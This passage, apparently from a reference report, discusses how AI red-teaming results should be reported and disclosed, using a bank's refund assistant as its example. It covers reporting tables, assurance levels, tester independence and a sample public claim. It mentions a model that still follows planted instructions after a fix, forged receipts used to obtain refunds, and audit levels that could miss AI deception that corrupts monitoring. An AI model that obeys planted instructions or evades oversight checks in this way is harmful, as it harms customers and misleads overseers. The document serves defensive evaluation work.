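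Finally, the firm receives the technical evidence, including at least a log of significant actions. The draft is due within two weeks of the end of the test. Regulators normally don't receive the technical evidence, and any full report they see must leave out details an attacker could use.

A provider that had run only a scan could not truthfully fill in most of these tables. But the specification was not written for AI, so the bank would need to add to it.

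| Part of the report | What to add for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Scope | Versions of the model, instructions and filters; document sources and memory; each tool and what it may do |
| Scenario table | Number of tries and successes, as well as "achieved" or "not achieved" |
| Target systems | Effects in payment or other records, and whether the assistant's reply mentioned them |
| Findings | How often the attack works, before and after repair |
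| Action log | Prompts, uploaded files, retrieved documents, tool requests and replies, with times |
| Technique table | ATLAS techniques alongside ATT&CK ones |
| New entry: judging | Who or what decided that an attack had worked, and how often it was wrong |
| New entry: instructions | What the provider told its testers, and any AI agents, to look for |

STAR-FS marks each finding as open or closed. Those two statuses work for a weak password, but not for a model that still follows a planted instruction one time in fifty after a fix. A report on an AI system needs a third status, such as "reduced", and should state how often the attack still works and what limits the damage, for example a cap on refunds.

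CSET notes that full logs allow detailed analysis but quickly become unwieldy, while summary scores are easy to compare but hide differences between individual attacks. The firm should therefore receive both. The entry on judging follows *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. A reader can use the error rates from that check to correct the success rate.

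The evidence for the last entry comes from *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), in which Feffer, Qian and colleagues rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions. One AI model followed each version to attack five models, including a copy of itself, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. On the most heavily guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named a specific lethal poison.

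The second gap is partly expected, since a general instruction lets the attacker settle for an easier harm. The first may reflect other differences between the five original texts, and a single model judged every reply. Still, a provider could lower a customer's score by telling its attackers to look only for something the system guards well. As Feffer and colleagues point out, an exercise can't certify the absence of harms left out of its instructions.

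### Proposals written for AI

STAR-FS covers live systems but was not designed for AI. Most reporting proposals written for AI were designed for frontier models (the most capable ones), not for live systems like the bank's assistant.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* is an early exception. It examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found no standard for what to disclose. Only three of the exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they found. The survey offers a list of questions to answer before, during and after a test, such as whether the testers' resources match the attacker's and who is responsible for repairs. The questions apply to any generative AI, including a deployed system. But they have no pass mark, so a company could answer all of them honestly and still have run a poor test, though its answers would help a buyer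 see that.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for developers' reports on tests of whether new frontier models know enough to help make chemical or biological weapons. A report should give the exact model version, the active safety measures, the number of runs and the margin of error. It should also state whether anyone compared the automated grader with human graders, and which results would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability.

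STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests that use fixed sets of questions, which McCaslin and colleagues distinguish from red teaming. It assesses how clearly a developer reports a test, not how good the test was. It does not cover security testing of deployed systems, though much of it would still suit an AI scan. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with the checklist, but all three reports predate STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether developers follow it.

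Brundage and colleagues' proposal, led by the auditing institute AVERI, also concerns frontier developers and covers their whole organisation, including security and internal use of AI. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence a reader can place in it.

| Level | Time | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
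| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, staff and processes | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
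| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. When they wrote in January 2026, auditors could carry out only AAL-1, and the top two levels needed further research. The bank could adopt the practice of stating what a test at a given level would miss, though it doesn't need a multi-year audit of its refund assistant. The levels measure access and time better than skill, so a weak team with months of access might still earn a high level.

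The International Network's July 2026 guidance explicitly excludes red-team testing and does not cover agents that use tools. A provider that cites it as a red-teaming standard has either misread it or hopes to mislead the buyer.

Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, from November 2026, comes closest to the bank's needs. They argue that independent verification organisations, which would check AI systems against set requirements, should serve companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. Each verification would apply to one defined service. The record would list the service's version, components, connected tools, permitted uses and human oversight, and anything the evaluators left out. If a company withheld evidence, "insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so the company could not pass by refusing access.

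The proposal covers deployed systems, but it treats adversarial testing as one of several skills and does not specify how hard evaluators must attack. The laws it surveys don't fill that gap for the bank. California created an official designation for such organisations in September 2026 but does not require anyone to hire one. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers.

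### What to publish and what to withhold

A detailed report can help attackers. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes government-led exercises in which expert teams try to tamper with frontier companies' systems. The government would classify the results so that adversaries can't use them to plan attacks, and share anonymised lessons among the companies. Sinha and colleagues add that flaws with no known fix may need longer delays before publication, especially in open-source models, whose developers can't repair copies that other people already have.

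Secrecy also shields weak tests from scrutiny. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions behind it, and suggest describing those instructions in general terms when the exact text would be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave out hazardous details if they gave those details to an independent body and published that body's statement. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full record to the company and an oversight body, relevant parts to others who need them, and a structured summary to the public.

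These proposals are compatible. Outsiders mainly need to know what the testers attacked, with what resources and with what result, and they can learn this without seeing a working attack. The bank could publish the number of forged receipts that succeeded but keep the receipts private. The list of exclusions is harder to publish safely, because a statement that nobody tested large claims suggests a target to fraudsters. But they could try a large claim without that hint, while customers and regulators have no other way to learn about the gap. The bank should publish its exclusions, after a short delay if it needs time to add a safeguard.

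### Who pays, who chooses and what small firms can afford

Brundage and colleagues think banning payment by results is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work from the company that chose it. Other industries have treated a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are only a few frontier developers, so their auditors might struggle to stay below such a limit. Kalkar and colleagues favour separating who pays from who evaluates. Under their plan, if a company disputed a finding, the administrator of a common fund would choose a second evaluator, and the fund would pay for it.

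Companies also exert control through access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who may examine their models, and that researchers who probe them without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. A fund would not solve this unless its evaluators also had a right of access.

One argument for letting the bank choose its tester is that the bank knows its refund business, and a tester assigned from a list might not. A bank that wants to find its own flaws also has little reason to hire a lenient tester, but it has more reason to when it wants a result to show to others. A reasonable compromise would let companies choose testers for private work but require an outside body to choose, or at least approve, the tester behind a public claim.

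Small firms could afford few of these arrangements. If a standard required weeks of expert attack before anyone could mention red teaming, small companies could say nothing about useful tests. Demand could also exceed the supply of good testers, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this would encourage corner-cutting. A lawsuit over a missed flaw could also cost a small testing firm far more than its fee.

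A rule that requires disclosure costs much less to follow than one that requires a set depth of testing. A shop with a simple chatbot could publish "one-day AI scan, chat only, results checked by one person", and readers would not mistake it for an adversary emulation. Kalkar and colleagues likewise think that only some systems need independent verification, depending on how severe and reversible the possible harm is.

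### A minimum public claim

The claim below, for the bank's assistant, was written for this reference. No standards body has adopted it, and its dates, version numbers and retest are invented.

> From 7 September to 16 October 2026, three outside testers spent a combined 90 working days imitating refund fraudsters on our live support assistant (version 3.2). They had three customer accounts, one of which we supplied, and changed their approach as the assistant responded. They obtained $315 in refunds with seven forged receipts, and our fraud team dismissed the alert. We now check claims against shops' records. In a retest of version 3.3, all 40 forged claims failed. Nobody tested claims above $50, dishonest employees or data theft. This statement expires on 31 March 2027, or sooner if we change the model, its tools or the refund limit.

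The table compares it with the usual sentence. The buyer here is another bank that is thinking of licensing the same assistant.

| | "Our AI has been red teamed" | The draft claim |
|---|---|---|
| What a buyer can conclude | Somebody attacked some version of the AI, in some way, at some time | A skilled outsider could once have got false refunds, and the repair stopped 40 further attempts. Large claims and data theft need a separate test |
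| What a regulator can conclude | Almost nothing, since a weekend scan might make the sentence true | The bank has made about a dozen statements that the contract, payment records and test logs can confirm or disprove |

The buyer should not assume that the result applies to its own service, because its fraud team, refund rules and connections to shops would differ. Kalkar and colleagues rightly say that a finding shouldn't transfer automatically to another setting. The version number is useful only if the bank records which model, instructions, filters and tools it covers. The expiry terms also affect the bank's plans, because raising the refund limit to $200 would end the claim immediately.

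A company could still mislead people with a claim in this form. The summary might make the results look better than the full report does, so the tester should confirm in writing that the summary is fair, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. The company could also pay for three tests and publish only the most favorable result. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing begins. If an outside body held those plans, a regulator could ask what happened to the other two tests.
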